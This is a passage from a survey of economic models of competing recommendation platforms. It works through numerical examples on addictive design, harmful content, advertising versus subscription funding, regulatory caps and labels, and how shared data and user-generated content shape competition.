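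The platform gives no exposure to creators below a certain level of ability and a substantial amount to those just above it. Under a mild condition, a platform that can also pay creators gives the most able money instead of more exposure. As advertising becomes more profitable, the platform relies more on money and shows fewer irrelevant videos.

### What the designs require, and what rivals would change

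| Design | What it aims to raise | What the platform must know |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley mediator | Stability and fairness to creators | Each user's satisfaction with each item, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Platform's own documents | Stability and topic coverage | The number of publishers and topics, and how the ranking scores a document's focus |
| Pay for what creators add | User welfare minus creators' costs | All items' scores, and the attention each position gets |
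| Weights for neglected users | User satisfaction | Each group's average satisfaction |
| Exposure by rank | Quality seen, average quality or both | The order of items by quality, and how steeply costs rise |
| Less sharp matching | Satisfaction and output combined | Creators' costs, and the value of extra output |
| Weaker regularisation | User welfare | How noisy the ratings are, and how creators will adapt |
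| Attention subsidies | Advertising revenue | Each item's quality and topic, and the range of creators' abilities and viewers' valuations |

Weights for neglected users are probably the easiest to use, since they need only group averages and the platform can correct them as results come in. A platform that doesn't know how much attention each position gets can still tune a pay rule by simulating creators' responses, but how well the rule works then depends on how accurate the simulation is.

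All these models assume a single platform. The Shapley mediator looks hard to sustain where rivals can take users from one another, because a competitor can fill the slots it leaves empty. Attention subsidies have a similar weakness. In the example above, a rival that carried the same two videos could show each viewer only the relevant one, for a gain of 1.4 instead of 0.8. If all the viewers moved there, each creator's audience would return to 100, and the gain would fall to 0.4. The subsidy is safer if creators post exclusively on the platform that provides it.

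A platform that pays creators for what they add could lose them to a rival, because they never earn more than engagement pay would give them for the same content and often earn much less. In the Shapley mediator example, the two creators would together earn 1.0 instead of 2.6, so a rival that offered ordinary engagement pay could attract both. The first platform could add a flat fee to keep them, but it would also have to pay the fee to creators who add nothing.

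Competing platforms may find it easier to keep weights for neglected users, since likes per view rose in the live test, though the test lasted only three weeks. A platform large enough that creators adapt to its estimates can also use weaker regularisation. A small platform whose creators make their videos for a larger one is closer to having a fixed catalogue, so stronger regularisation may suit it better.

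## Rival platforms competing for limited attention

When a platform makes its feed harder to leave, through its recommendations or through features such as infinite scrolling and intrusive notifications, some of the time it gains comes from rivals. Economists call this business stealing. Rivals can respond in kind or try to offer an app that people are glad to have. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2023) shows that the outcome depends largely on how much time users have to spare.

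### The model

The model has one user, who stands for all users, and K identical platforms. The user can join any number of them, which is called multi-homing, and gets

user's payoff = Σ_k u(a_k, d_k) − C(Σ_k a_k)

where the sums run over the platforms the user has joined, a_k is the time spent on platform k and d_k is that platform's addictiveness. C is the cost of the time, including whatever else the user could have done with it. Total time can't exceed a limit, A. A user who joins nothing gets zero.

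Making a platform more addictive lowers the user's utility from any given amount of time on it, but raises the value of spending a little more time. Users therefore prefer to join less addictive platforms, but once they join, they spend more time on the more addictive ones.

The game has two steps:

1. All platforms choose their addictiveness at the same time, and the user sees what they chose.
2. The user decides which platforms to join and how to divide their time.

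Joining is free, and each platform earns advertising revenue in proportion to the time it gets.

One of the paper's utility functions is u = 1 − exp(−(a − d)), where a is the time a user spends on the platform and d is the platform's addictiveness. If we measure time in hours, an addictiveness of 0.1 means the user needs six extra minutes to get the same enjoyment. Half an hour on the platform then gives a utility of 0.33 instead of 0.39, but the next minute adds about 11% more utility than it would if the platform weren't addictive.

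Ichihashi and Kim justify this with habit formation. Early use sets a standard for later use, so the same half hour feels like less and the user wants more. A far-sighted self decides what to join, and short-sighted selves decide how long to stay, much as in Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model. The maths also fits a platform that demands personal data at sign-up, which makes joining less attractive, and uses it to personalise the feed, which makes staying more attractive.

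### When a second platform helps

Competition keeps platforms from being as unpleasant as a monopolist could be, because a user with two platforms can drop one and still have the other. But a user who keeps both will give more time to the more addictive one, so competition also rewards addictiveness. In equilibrium, each platform raises its addictiveness until the user is indifferent between keeping it and dropping it.

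Suppose time costs the user 0.5 per hour and the limit is 24 minutes. A monopolist gets all 24 minutes without being addictive, because even the last minute is worth more to the user than it costs. The user's payoff is 0.130.

With two platforms and no addictiveness, the user would spend 12 minutes on each and receive a payoff of 0.163. If one platform raises its addictiveness to 1.8 minutes, it gets 12.9 minutes of the user's time and its rival gets 11.1. The user's payoff falls to 0.138, still more than the 0.130 from dropping the addictive platform. The rival has the same incentive, and both platforms end up with an addictiveness of 2.0 minutes. Each then gets 12 minutes again, but the user's payoff is 0.107, less than under monopoly.

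Now suppose the limit is 72 minutes. A monopolist with no addictive features would get only 42 minutes. By raising addictiveness to 18 minutes, it gets a full hour and leaves the user barely willing to join. Two competing platforms can't go that far, because the user would drop one of them. They stop at 12 minutes of addictiveness, and the user gets 0.050 instead of nothing.

| Time limit (minutes) | Addictiveness, one platform (minutes) | Addictiveness, two platforms (minutes) | User's payoff, one platform | User's payoff, two platforms |
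|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.130 | 0.107 |
| 36 | 0 | 4.2 | 0.151 | 0.112 |
| 72 | 18.4 | 12.4 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 120 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 0 | 0 |

With these functions, the second platform starts to help the user when the time limit reaches about 49 minutes. The benefit is gone at 120 minutes because the user has time for everything they want from both platforms. Dropping one wouldn't free up any time that the user wanted for the other, so each platform behaves like a monopolist. This last effect depends on the user giving up the same amount of value for every hour they spend.

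### Two services with one owner

In the table, adding a second platform gives the user another service and also introduces competition over addictiveness. For the user with 24 minutes, the second service raises the payoff by 0.033, and the competition then lowers it by 0.056.

Ichihashi and Kim isolate the effect of rivalry by comparing competing platforms with a common owner who offers the same services as a bundle. This comparison is closer to what a regulator has to consider when one social media company wants to buy another. The common owner chooses no addictiveness at either 24 or 72 minutes, because a user with two good services willingly spends up to 83 minutes on them. The user's payoff is 0.163 at 24 minutes and 0.302 at 72 minutes, and the second figure is six times what the user gets from competing platforms. The second platform therefore helped the user at 72 minutes only by adding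 a service.

In this example, the common owner is never worse for the user than two rivals, but it can be if each extra hour takes more from the user than the last. Suppose there is no time limit and the time spent reduces the user's benefit by half the square of the hours. A common owner then raises addictiveness to about 14 minutes, which leaves the user with a net benefit of zero. Two rivals raise it to only about 5 minutes, which leaves the user with 0.22.

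Ichihashi and Kim prove that the user is better off when the platforms have a common owner than when they compete, if time is scarce enough. If time is plentiful enough, competition is at least as good for the user. They also show that, under a mild condition on the utility function, any finite amount of time becomes scarce once there are enough platforms.

A common argument for antitrust action is that it would weaken the incentive for addictive design. *Algorithmic Addiction by Design* (2025) suggests that competition enforcers could do this with remedies as strong as splitting social media platforms from the rest of their parent companies. Ichihashi and Kim's results support breaking up a company that owns several platforms if the extra time users spend because of addictive features would otherwise go to sleep, work or friends. If most of that time would go to other apps, a break-up could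 make the features more addictive.

The result depends on several assumptions. If the user could join only one platform, competition would drive addictiveness to zero, because each platform would have to persuade the user to choose it over its rivals. Competition also improves services when a feature makes them both more valuable and harder to leave, as a better-matched feed might. The model also assumes that the platforms are identical and that the user foresees all the harm. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions.

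### An arms race that platforms would like to end

The monopolist in the 24-minute example earns the same revenue at any level of addictiveness that doesn't make the user leave. Ichihashi and Kim assume that it chooses the level that is best for the user. This assumption is unnecessary if addictive features cost even a little to build.

Such costs also turn the competition into an arms race. Suppose an hour of attention earns a platform 1 unit of revenue, and addictiveness of d hours costs it 10 × d². With two platforms and a 24-minute limit, each extra minute of addictiveness takes half a minute from the rival. Both platforms therefore choose 1.5 minutes of addictiveness and spend about 3% of their revenue on it. Neither gains any of the user's time, and the user's payoff is 0.121 instead of 0.163.

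Both platforms and the user would be better off if the platforms agreed to stop using addictive design. But either platform could then raise its profit by about 3% by breaking the agreement, so somebody would have to enforce it. Ichihashi and Kim suggest collective limits on particular features, such as infinite scrolling. They also prove that when addictive design is costly enough, competing platforms are more addictive than platforms with a common owner, however much time users have.

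### Limiting time on the apps

A regulator that can't observe addictiveness could limit how long people use the platforms. In 2003, Thailand banned young people from playing online games between 22:00 and 06:00, and South Korea passed a similar law in 2011.

In the 72-minute example, limiting use of a monopoly platform to 42 minutes removes the platform's incentive to be addictive. The user's payoff rises from zero to 0.153, even though the user has half an hour less to spend there.

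With two platforms, a limit on total time works less well because the platforms still compete over how the user divides it. The best total limit is about 32 minutes, which cuts addictiveness from 12 minutes to 3 and raises the payoff from 0.050 to 0.113. A separate limit of 36 minutes on each platform works much better. The user can still spend all 72 minutes, but neither platform can take time from the other, so addictiveness falls to zero and the payoff rises to 0.302. The SMART Act, a bill proposed in the US Senate under which companies would limit time on their own services, was closer to this approach.

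People can't get the same result by setting limits for themselves. One person's limit doesn't affect how a platform designs its feed, so in the model everyone chooses the loosest limit available, even though they would all be better off if everyone had a strict one. The model leaves out that people may also set limits to restrain their own future use.

### Charging users instead of advertisers

A platform that charges a flat joining fee and shows no advertisements earns nothing from the extra time users spend on it. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, such platforms choose zero addictiveness, which makes their service worth more to users, and then charge for it.

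Fees can leave the user worse off than free, addictive services do. With two platforms and a 24-minute limit, each platform charges 0.033 and the user is left with 0.097, compared with 0.107 when the services are free and addictive. With a 72-minute limit, each charges 0.149 and the user is left with 0.004 instead of 0.050. A monopolist that charges a fee takes the user's entire gain.

Addictive services are closer rivals than less addictive ones in one respect, because a user who drops one can spend the freed time on another, where extra minutes are worth more. To avoid being dropped, each platform has to leave the user at least as well off as they would be without it. Ichihashi and Kim prove that the user always does better with free, addictive services when there are at least two platforms and total time on them is fixed.

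In *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024) also compare platforms funded by advertising with those funded by subscriptions, focusing on harmful content. In their model, users choose how long to stay, and advertisements add to the time it takes to view each minute of content. A platform funded by advertising can profit from showing harmful posts if those posts make users stay longer. A subscription platform has no such incentive, because harmful posts reduce what people will pay.

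For example, suppose harmful posts raise a user's time from 30 to 40 minutes a day but reduce what the service is worth to that user from $10 to $8 a month. If advertising brings in one cent per minute, showing the posts raises monthly revenue from $9 to $12. A platform that charges users what the service is worth to them would lose $2 a month by showing the posts.

The subscription result can fail when users benefit from one another's activity. If the extra time everyone spends posting and replying makes the service worth another $3 to each user, the subscription platform could charge $11 and would show the harmful posts too. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues find that this can happen when harmful content raises total engagement and the platform has a large user base that isn't very sensitive to price. They also show that an advertising-funded platform may promote harmful posts while publicly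 removing some of them, because users like to see rule-breakers punished.

Some evidence supports the advertising side of the argument. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 742 people installed a browser extension that hid toxic posts and comments from some of them for six weeks. The participants with filtered feeds spent 9% less time on Facebook and saw 27% fewer advertisements there, but spent more time on sites where the extension hid nothing. A platform that hid toxic content while its competitors did not would therefore probably lose revenue, and its users would spend some of that time on competing platforms.

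The same researchers ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people to see whether toxic posts also make users worse off. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. They seemed to want more money to read hateful posts again than to read neutral ones, but profanity made no significant difference to the amount they wanted. The model's pattern, in which content holds attention and harms users, may therefore fit hateful posts better than profane ones.

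*Engagement vs. Commitment* (Yan and Miller, 2026) found that polarising articles kept readers on a major European news website longer but made them less likely to subscribe. Subscriptions should work best for this kind of business, because a news site has weaker network effects than a social network.

A subscription service may also have to compete with a free one. Bhargava (2023), in *If It's Enraging, it is Engaging*, models this competition with users who differ in their taste for addictive design. Suppose 30% of them like it, the rest dislike it to varying degrees, and both services have equally good content. The paper's demand formula then implies that the subscription service does best with a price proportional to its rival's addictiveness. If the free service became twice as addictive, the subscription service would double its price and still attract 35% of users. Having an alternative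 would do little to protect people who dislike addictive design. Bhargava also finds that the subscription service struggles when users want to be on the service everyone else uses, and proposes taxing the free platform's revenue to subsidise subscriptions.

### When an addictive rival leads to fewer advertisements

In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a user decides once which platforms to join. By contrast, *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models a user who decides every day whether to open an app, based on past experience with it. The app can show content that earns more now or content that raises the user's interest.

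In one example, Instagram earns 1 unit of revenue on each day the user opens the app, and revenue loses 5% of its value for each day of delay. The user opens the app on 60% of days, and Instagram can raise that to 90% by giving up 6 units of revenue on the first day. Its expected total is 12.4 units if it doesn't and 18.1 − 6 = 12.1 units if it does, so it leaves the user's interest unchanged.

Then Instagram's competitors become more addictive. A user who skips a day on Instagram may now get hooked on something else, which halves the chance that they open Instagram the next day.

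| Instagram's competitors | Total revenue, interest left alone | Total revenue, interest raised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.4 | 12.1 |
| More addictive | 9.4 | 10.7 |

Instagram now loses more when the user stays away for a day, so it gives up some earnings to keep them. In the long run, the user opens the app on about 82% of days instead of 60%, but Instagram earns less than it did before its competitors changed.

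Calvano and colleagues interpret the lost revenue as Instagram showing fewer advertisements, which would be much like a price cut. In *Essays on Economics of Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025) found roughly one advertisement for every eight posts and comments on Facebook.

But Calvano and colleagues also call the user who opens Instagram on 90% of days addicted, and say that Instagram responds by becoming more addictive. The maths is the same under both descriptions. If Instagram wins the user's interest by cutting advertisements, the user gains from the rivals' design changes. If it does so with more compulsive content, the user may be worse off on every app, as in Ichihashi and Kim's model when time is scarce. The example also holds the competitors' behaviour fixed, so it doesn't show what happens once they respond to Instagram.

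How an addictive rival affects an app's incentive to cut advertising depends on how popular the app already is. For Instagram, raising the chance of a daily visit from 60% to 90% is worth 5.7 units against ordinary competitors and 7.3 against addictive ones, where a missed day halves the chance of a visit the next day. For an app that users open on only 20% of days, raising the chance to 50% is also worth 5.7 units against ordinary competitors but only 4.3 against addictive ones, so an addictive rival gives an unpopular app less reason to cut its advertising.

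## A dominant platform, a smaller rival and users who overlook harm

Unlike Ichihashi and Kim, Banchio and colleagues assume in *Addictive Platform Design* that one platform is better than the other and that some users ignore the harm when choosing a platform. In this model, people who leave the dominant platform for a healthier one can make everybody worse off, including themselves.

### The model

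Two platforms, an incumbent and an entrant, each choose what share of their feed to fill with harmful content, which makes users stay longer but leaves them worse off. Examples include posts that encourage doomscrolling, divisive political posts and heavily curated fitness photos. Users see how much harmful content each platform has chosen and then join one platform or neither. Platforms earn more when their users spend more time on them.

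The incumbent has an advantage, perhaps because it has more data. If both platforms showed the same share of harmful content, every user would get more from the incumbent. Foresighted users (the paper calls them rational) take the harm into account when they choose a platform. Naive users don't, either because the pleasure is immediate and the harm gradual, or because they think the harm happens only to other people. On the same platform, both kinds of user spend the same amount of time and suffer the same harm.

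In the paper's numerical example, if h is the harmful share of a feed, from 0 to 1:

- utility on the incumbent = (3 + h)² + 1 − 21h
- utility on the entrant = (1.5 + h)² + 1 − 21h
- time on the incumbent = 6 + 2h

Joining neither platform gives a utility of zero, and the units are arbitrary. Naive users ignore the harm term, 20h, so the more harmful content a platform shows, the more they like it. They expect an entirely harmful feed on the incumbent to be worth 16, but it is worth −4.

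### Are foresighted users worth keeping?

An entirely harmful feed earns the incumbent 8 units of time per user, but only naive users will join. Without a rival, the incumbent could keep everyone by cutting the harmful share to 70%, where foresighted users just break even, and would earn 7.40 units per user. But the entrant can offer a feed with no harmful content, which is worth 3.25 to foresighted users. To be sure of keeping them, the incumbent has to match that value by cutting its harmful share to 46%, which earns it 6.93 units per user.

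If 5% of users are foresighted, the incumbent earns 0.95 × 8 = 7.60 by exploiting the other 95%, more than it would earn from either alternative. It therefore shows only harmful content, and the foresighted users go to the entrant. Since these users have no other acceptable platform, the entrant raises its own harmful share to 18%, the point at which they gain nothing by joining.

If 20% of users are foresighted, the incumbent earns only 6.40 by exploiting the naive ones. It earns more by cutting harmful content to 46% of what it shows and keeping all users. The entrant shows no harmful content and has no users, but the incumbent doesn't go above 46% because users could switch to the entrant.

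If 10% of users are foresighted, exploiting naive users earns the incumbent 7.20, and no pair of fixed shares of harmful content is stable. When the incumbent shows only harmful content and the entrant shows 18%, the incumbent can win back foresighted users by cutting its harmful share to just below 70%. The entrant then cuts its own share slightly, and the two keep undercutting each other until the incumbent reaches 60%. At 60%, keeping all users earns the incumbent no more than exploiting naive ones, so it returns to 100% and the cycle starts again. In equilibrium, both platforms choose their shares at random. The incumbent shows only harmful content 95% of the time and otherwise picks a share between 60% and 70%.

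The table gives users' expected utility, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Foresighted users | Incumbent's harmful share | Entrant's harmful share | Naive users' utility | Foresighted users' utility | Average utility | Average under monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 18% | −4 | 0 | −3.80 | −3.80 |
| 10% | Usually 100% | 11–18% | −3.79 | 0.21 | −3.39 | 0 |
| 20% | 46% | 0% | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 0 |

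The market changes from one pattern to the next when 7.5% and 13.4% of users are foresighted.

In the middle row, competition leaves users worse off than monopoly because it makes foresighted users harder to keep. A monopolist would keep them, since 7.40 is more than 7.20, and would have to limit harmful content to do so, which would also protect naive users. With a rival, the incumbent usually gives up on foresighted users and exploits the naive ones.

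Banchio and colleagues prove that the general pattern holds when the incumbent's advantage is large enough that naive users stay even if the incumbent moderates its feed and the entrant doesn't. In that case, competition doesn't change average welfare below the lower threshold, lowers it just above that threshold, and raises it above the upper one. In the numerical example, competition lowers average welfare everywhere between the two thresholds.

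### Why everyone does better when nobody leaves

The paper's main theorem is that, within a single market, user welfare is higher in an equilibrium where everyone joins the incumbent than in any equilibrium where some users join the entrant. This is true however small the incumbent's advantage is.

If everyone joins the incumbent, foresighted users must benefit at least as much as they would from a harmless feed on the entrant, or the entrant could attract them. Naive users see the same feed, so they get the same benefit. If the two groups join different platforms, the one with only naive users has no reason to limit harmful content, so it shows nothing else. The other platform can then raise its harmful share until foresighted users gain nothing. When the platforms randomise, the incumbent never shows less harmful content than it would if it kept everyone, and often shows more.

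A regulator can't predict a policy's effects from the theorem alone, because a policy changes the market. When the incumbent's advantage is large, each market has only one equilibrium, so the theorem compares that equilibrium with an outcome that wouldn't occur. Keeping everyone on the incumbent isn't ideal either. Users would be best off if they all joined an incumbent with no harmful content, which would give each of them 10 in the example, but this never happens because the incumbent could always add a little harmful content without losing anyone.

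The equilibrium in which everyone stays also depends on an entrant that has no users and earns nothing. If staying in business costs money, the entrant may close. The incumbent could then raise its harmful share from 46% to 70%, and users' utility would fall from 3.25 to zero. Banchio and colleagues acknowledge this risk but don't model the decision to enter or leave the market.

### Helping the smaller platform

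Interoperability rules let people on one platform interact with people on another, and data portability rules let them take their data when they switch platforms. Both should reduce the incumbent's advantage. Suppose such a rule makes the entrant's harmless content more valuable, raising the value of a feed with no harmful content from 3.25 to 5.

| Foresighted users | Average utility before | Average utility after |
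|---|---|---|
| 5% | −3.80 | −3.80 |
| 15% | 3.25 | −2.95 |
| 20% | 3.25 | 5.00 |

When 5% of users are foresighted, the entrant uses the improvement to raise its harmful share from 18% to 26%. Its users still gain nothing, and naive users remain on an entirely harmful feed. When 20% are foresighted, the incumbent has to cut its harmful share from 46% to 34% to keep them, which benefits everyone. When 15% are foresighted, the cut would lower the incumbent's earnings to 6.68, less than the 6.80 it can earn from naive users alone, so it usually exploits naive users instead.

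*When Competition Needs Awareness* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the paper, concludes that reducing the incumbent's advantage benefits users only if the incumbent prioritizes attracting foresighted users. A regulator would therefore need some idea of how many users are foresighted before requiring interoperability. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already requires interoperability for large messaging services, but not for social media feeds.

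If a policy removed the advantage altogether, both platforms could end up showing no harmful content. The paper proves that this equilibrium exists when enough users are foresighted. If the entrant in the example became identical to the incumbent, the paper's condition would require about 73% of users to be foresighted. That threshold may be hard to meet. An earlier version, *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2025), cites evidence that up to 60% of social media users have problems with self-control.

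### Warning labels and age limits

Warning labels, such as those California requires, may turn some naive users into foresighted ones. In the first table, increasing the foresighted share from 5% to 20% raises average utility from −3.80 to 3.25. Most of that gain comes when the share passes 13.4% and the incumbent starts to moderate its feed. A campaign that raised the share from 5% to 7% would help only the people it persuaded, whose utility would rise from −4 to zero.

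Labels can also increase concentration. In the example, the incumbent has 95% of users when 5% of users are foresighted and 100% when 20% are. Users are better off in the second case as long as the entrant survives.

Whether labels work depends on why users are naive. Teenagers in the United States often believe that social media harms other people but not themselves, so a general warning might not change their minds. People who know about the harm but can't resist social media may need something stronger than information. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy programme at the Brookings Institution, suggests that platforms could regularly prompt users to set time limits, or apply default limits that users can change.

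Banning children from social media, as Australia has done for those under 16, could also affect the adults who remain. Suppose 12 of a platform's 100 users are foresighted and a ban removes 20 naive children. The foresighted share rises to 15%, which is enough for the incumbent in the example to moderate its feed for everyone else.

### Limits on harmful content

A regulator could instead cap the share of harmful content on both platforms. The European Union's Digital Services Act takes a roughly similar approach, requiring very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their recommendation systems create. In the example, if the cap is 46% or lower, the incumbent shows as much harmful content as the cap allows, and everyone joins the incumbent.

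A much looser cap can also work, because it makes naive users less profitable to exploit. With 10% foresighted users and a cap of 80%, exploiting naive users earns the incumbent 0.9 × 7.6 = 6.84 instead of 7.20. Keeping everyone earns 6.93, so the incumbent cuts its harmful share to 46%, and average utility rises from −3.39 to 3.25. With 5% foresighted users, the same effect would require a cap of about 64%.

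A cap can also make it safer to help the entrant. In the second table, improving the entrant when 15% of users are foresighted lowers average utility to −2.95. With a 90% cap as well, average utility rises to 5. This is the clearest example of why Banchio and colleagues recommend designing competition policy and user protection together.

The cap has to apply to both platforms. *Misinformation Regulation in the Presence of Competition between Social Media Platforms* (Sasaki and Langbort, 2024) looks for conditions under which a popular platform can tighten its own rules without losing users to laxer rivals. In Banchio and colleagues' model, an incumbent with only a small advantage could similarly lose naive users, who may prefer an entrant that shows more harmful content. A regulator would also have to measure the harmful share, which is difficult when the same post can harm one person and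 not another.

### How much extra time does harmful content bring?

The thresholds in the example are low because harmful content adds little to the time users spend. Raising the harmful share from 46% to 100% increases time per user by only 15%, so the incumbent won't do this if it would lose more than 13.4% of its users. In general, if harmful content raises time per user by a proportion g, and every minute earns the same revenue, the incumbent prefers to moderate when the foresighted share of users is above g/(1 + g). If harmful content doubled the time users spent, more than half of users would have to be foresighted for the incumbent to prefer moderation.

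Two experiments give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic content on Facebook, which reduced time on the site by 9% and would put the threshold at about 9%. In an experiment with 8 million people on an Indian platform similar to TikTok, Kalra (2025) replaced the ranking algorithm with random recommendations for some users. Those users saw 27% fewer toxic posts and used the platform 35% less. The threshold would be 35% if the whole drop in usage came from seeing less harmful content, but a random feed also shows fewer of the videos that users enjoy for good reasons, so the true effect is probably much smaller. Toxic posts are also only one kind of harmful content in the model.

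Nobody yet has good estimates of how many users are foresighted in any real market. *Contestability and Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms*, a 2025 presentation by Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, describes an experiment to estimate both that share and the incumbent's advantage for Instagram against TikTok and X against Threads. For now, it uses these markets only as illustrations. It suggests that Instagram and TikTok, with their many young users, may be in a range where helping the smaller platform wouldn't improve matters. X may have lost the users most sensitive to harmful content and now cater to those who remain.

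### Creators, learning and users who feel trapped

The platforms in this model set the harmful share of their feeds directly, as if they made the content themselves. *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (2025) instead treats content quality as a result of users' activity, which platforms don't control.

Adding creators to the model could weaken the entrant's threat. Suppose creators make posts for the incumbent's ranking and then copy them to the entrant, so the entrant can't get its harmful share below 10%. If 20% of users are foresighted, the best feed the entrant could offer would be worth 1.46 instead of 3.25. The incumbent could then show 59% harmful content instead of 46% and still keep every user. The entrant would be a stronger threat if it attracted creators who wanted to make something different.

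The model also fixes the number of naive users, although people may notice the harm as a feed gets worse. If 10% of users are foresighted and an entirely harmful feed would make another 5% notice the harm, the incumbent earns 6.80 instead of 7.20 from exploiting the rest, so it does better by moderating. Such learning doesn't guarantee that competition helps, however. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (2026) models contracts that exploit naive consumers, who can recognize the exploitation if they make the mental effort. Even in that model, competition can lead to deeper exploitation than monopoly and may lower consumer welfare.

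Other users may understand the harm but feel unable to leave. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) describes an experiment in which many American college students used platforms that they wished didn't exist. These students would learn nothing new from a warning label.

Banchio and colleagues also replace naive users with captive ones, who stay with the incumbent whatever it shows, and find much the same results. If many users are captive, the incumbent exploits them and lets the others go, but if few are, it moderates its feed and keeps everyone. Making it easier to switch can therefore increase the incumbent's market share. Interoperability looks more promising here than in the main model, since it could free captive users as well as improve the entrant.

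### Using both platforms, and following friends

Many people use more than one platform. Banchio and colleagues prove that if some users join both platforms and the entrant gets some of users' time, no user gets positive utility in any pure equilibrium. Everyone is therefore still better off when all users join only the incumbent. The proof doesn't cover equilibria in which the platforms randomise, or show that there is an equilibrium in which some users join both platforms.

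Multi-homing is also odd in this extension, because users who join both platforms spend all their time on one of them. A user enjoys the tenth minute on a platform as much as the first, and so has no reason to divide time between two feeds unless they are equally good per minute. Ichihashi and Kim instead assume that each extra minute on the same platform is worth less than the last, which gives users a reason to split their time. The extension is therefore of little use for understanding someone who splits an hour evenly between Instagram and TikTok.

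The main result also holds when a platform becomes more valuable as more people join, at least in pure equilibria where the incumbent has more users. These network effects make it easier for the incumbent to keep everyone. But the proof assumes that an entrant with no harmful content is worth joining even if nobody else is there. This assumption is plausible for a feed of short videos by strangers, but much less plausible for an app people use to keep up with friends. If an entrant with no users is worth nothing to join, it can't attract foresighted users one at a time, and the incumbent can treat them much as a monopolist would.

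The extension also counts only the total share of users on each platform. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) finds that people value connections to those they often see in person far more than connections to people they never meet offline. A small entrant could therefore appeal to friends who moved together, while a much larger one might be of little use to someone whose friends all stayed behind.

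## Rival platforms that depend on users for data and content

The platforms in the last two sections choose how good or harmful their feeds are. On a real platform, much of that depends on who joins, because the recommendation system learns from users' clicks and shows content that users and creators supply. A platform can therefore be better than its rival just because it is bigger.

### When users supply the data

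*Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) models two platforms that compete through their learning algorithms. Each platform commits to an algorithm, and each user then picks one platform and stays there. The algorithms solve a bandit problem, repeatedly choosing among options of unknown value and learning from the results. All users have the same tastes, so whatever a platform learns from one user helps it serve the others.

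Suppose ten users open an app on each of five days. A familiar kind of video is worth 5 points a day to each of them. A new kind has a 20% chance of being worth 10 points a day to each of them and is otherwise worth nothing. On the first day only, the platform can test the new kind by showing it to each user with some probability, and a single viewing reveals its value. A user who is shown the new kind loses 3 points on average that day. Everyone on the platform then gains an average of 1 point a day for the other four days, because the platform switches to the new kind if it is good.

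| Chance that a user gets the test | Points per user, one user on the platform | Points per user, ten users on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 3% | 25.0 | 26.0 |
| 25% | 25.3 | 28.0 |
| 100% | 26.0 | 26.0 |

The best algorithm always tests when it has one user, but when it has ten, it tests only about a quarter of them. This finds the answer 94% of the time and spares most users the drawbacks of being tested.

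Suppose the platforms keep their data separate and all ten users are on platform A. A user who moved to platform B alone would be B's only source of data, so B could offer that user at most 26 points. A can therefore keep everyone with any algorithm that gives them at least 26, including one that wastefully tests all ten. If all ten moved together to a B that tested a quarter of them, each would get 28, but no user gains by moving first.

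Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a general version of this, under mild assumptions about how algorithms improve with data. When platforms keep their data separate, users can end up anywhere between the best outcome for a lone user and the best outcome for everyone together, but not outside that range. The worst outcome is realistic if one platform enters the market first and attracts all the users, because it then only has to match what a newcomer could offer one person. It can offer even less if it has had time to collect data before the newcomer arrives.

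Some policy reports have proposed that platforms share their data. This removes A's advantage but leads both platforms to test less. Suppose both test new videos on a quarter of their users. If B stops testing, a user who moves there avoids the test, still benefits from what A learns, and gets 28.7 points instead of 28.0. A then has to test less to keep its users. In equilibrium, the platforms test on only about 3% of users, so 73% of the time they never learn whether the new videos are good, and everyone gets 26 points again.

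Free-riding cancels the whole benefit of the extra data in this case because a single viewing reveals everything, so a user who gets the test learns nothing more from other users' tests. Jagadeesan and colleagues also study a case in which each viewing gives only noisy evidence and users care equally about the present and the future. Sharing data then leads to only one outcome, in which both platforms use the same algorithm. Users do better than in the worst outcome with separate data, but worse than in the best one. Data sharing therefore looks most useful where a dominant platform has already settled on a mediocre algorithm.

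If users are impatient and care only about the next recommendation, they don't benefit from data the platform has yet to collect, and competition does deliver the algorithm they want. In *A Tale of Two Recommendation Algorithms*, Cao, Ma and colleagues (2022) study users who can be on both platforms, and also find that firms competing for attention explore less than a monopolist would. This could benefit creators, since heavy exploration weakened the reward for serving a niche in the exposure games described earlier.

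### When users supply the content

In *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content*, two platforms choose how much advertising to show, and the quality of their content depends on who posts there. A user's utility from a platform is

average quality of posts + β × the platform's share of all users − advertising level

where β measures how much the user cares about the platform's size. It varies evenly between 0 and 1 across users. Those with a low β care most about quality and are also assumed to write the best posts, with quality falling by λ between β = 0 and β = 1.

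If the larger platform shows more advertisements, its best contributors are the first to leave. The smaller platform therefore has better posts on average, by λ/2. This gap stays the same as more people move, because each newcomer is a better contributor than those left behind but a worse one than those already on the smaller platform, so both averages fall together. With λ = 0.1, the paper's formulas give:

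| Extra advertising on the larger platform | Share of users on the other platform |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
| 0.03 | 10% |
| 0.07 | 20% |
| 0.075 | 25% |
| More than 0.075 | 100% |

In the second row, the last user to move has β = 0.1 and loses 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.08 by joining a smaller platform. This equals the user's gain from better posts (0.05) and lighter advertising (0.03). At first, it takes more advertising to drive away each further user, because the remaining users care more about size. But departures also shrink the larger platform's size advantage, and once a quarter of users have left, this effect outweighs the first. Each departure then makes the next one easier until nobody is left. A large platform can therefore lose its best contributors gradually before all the remaining users leave at once.

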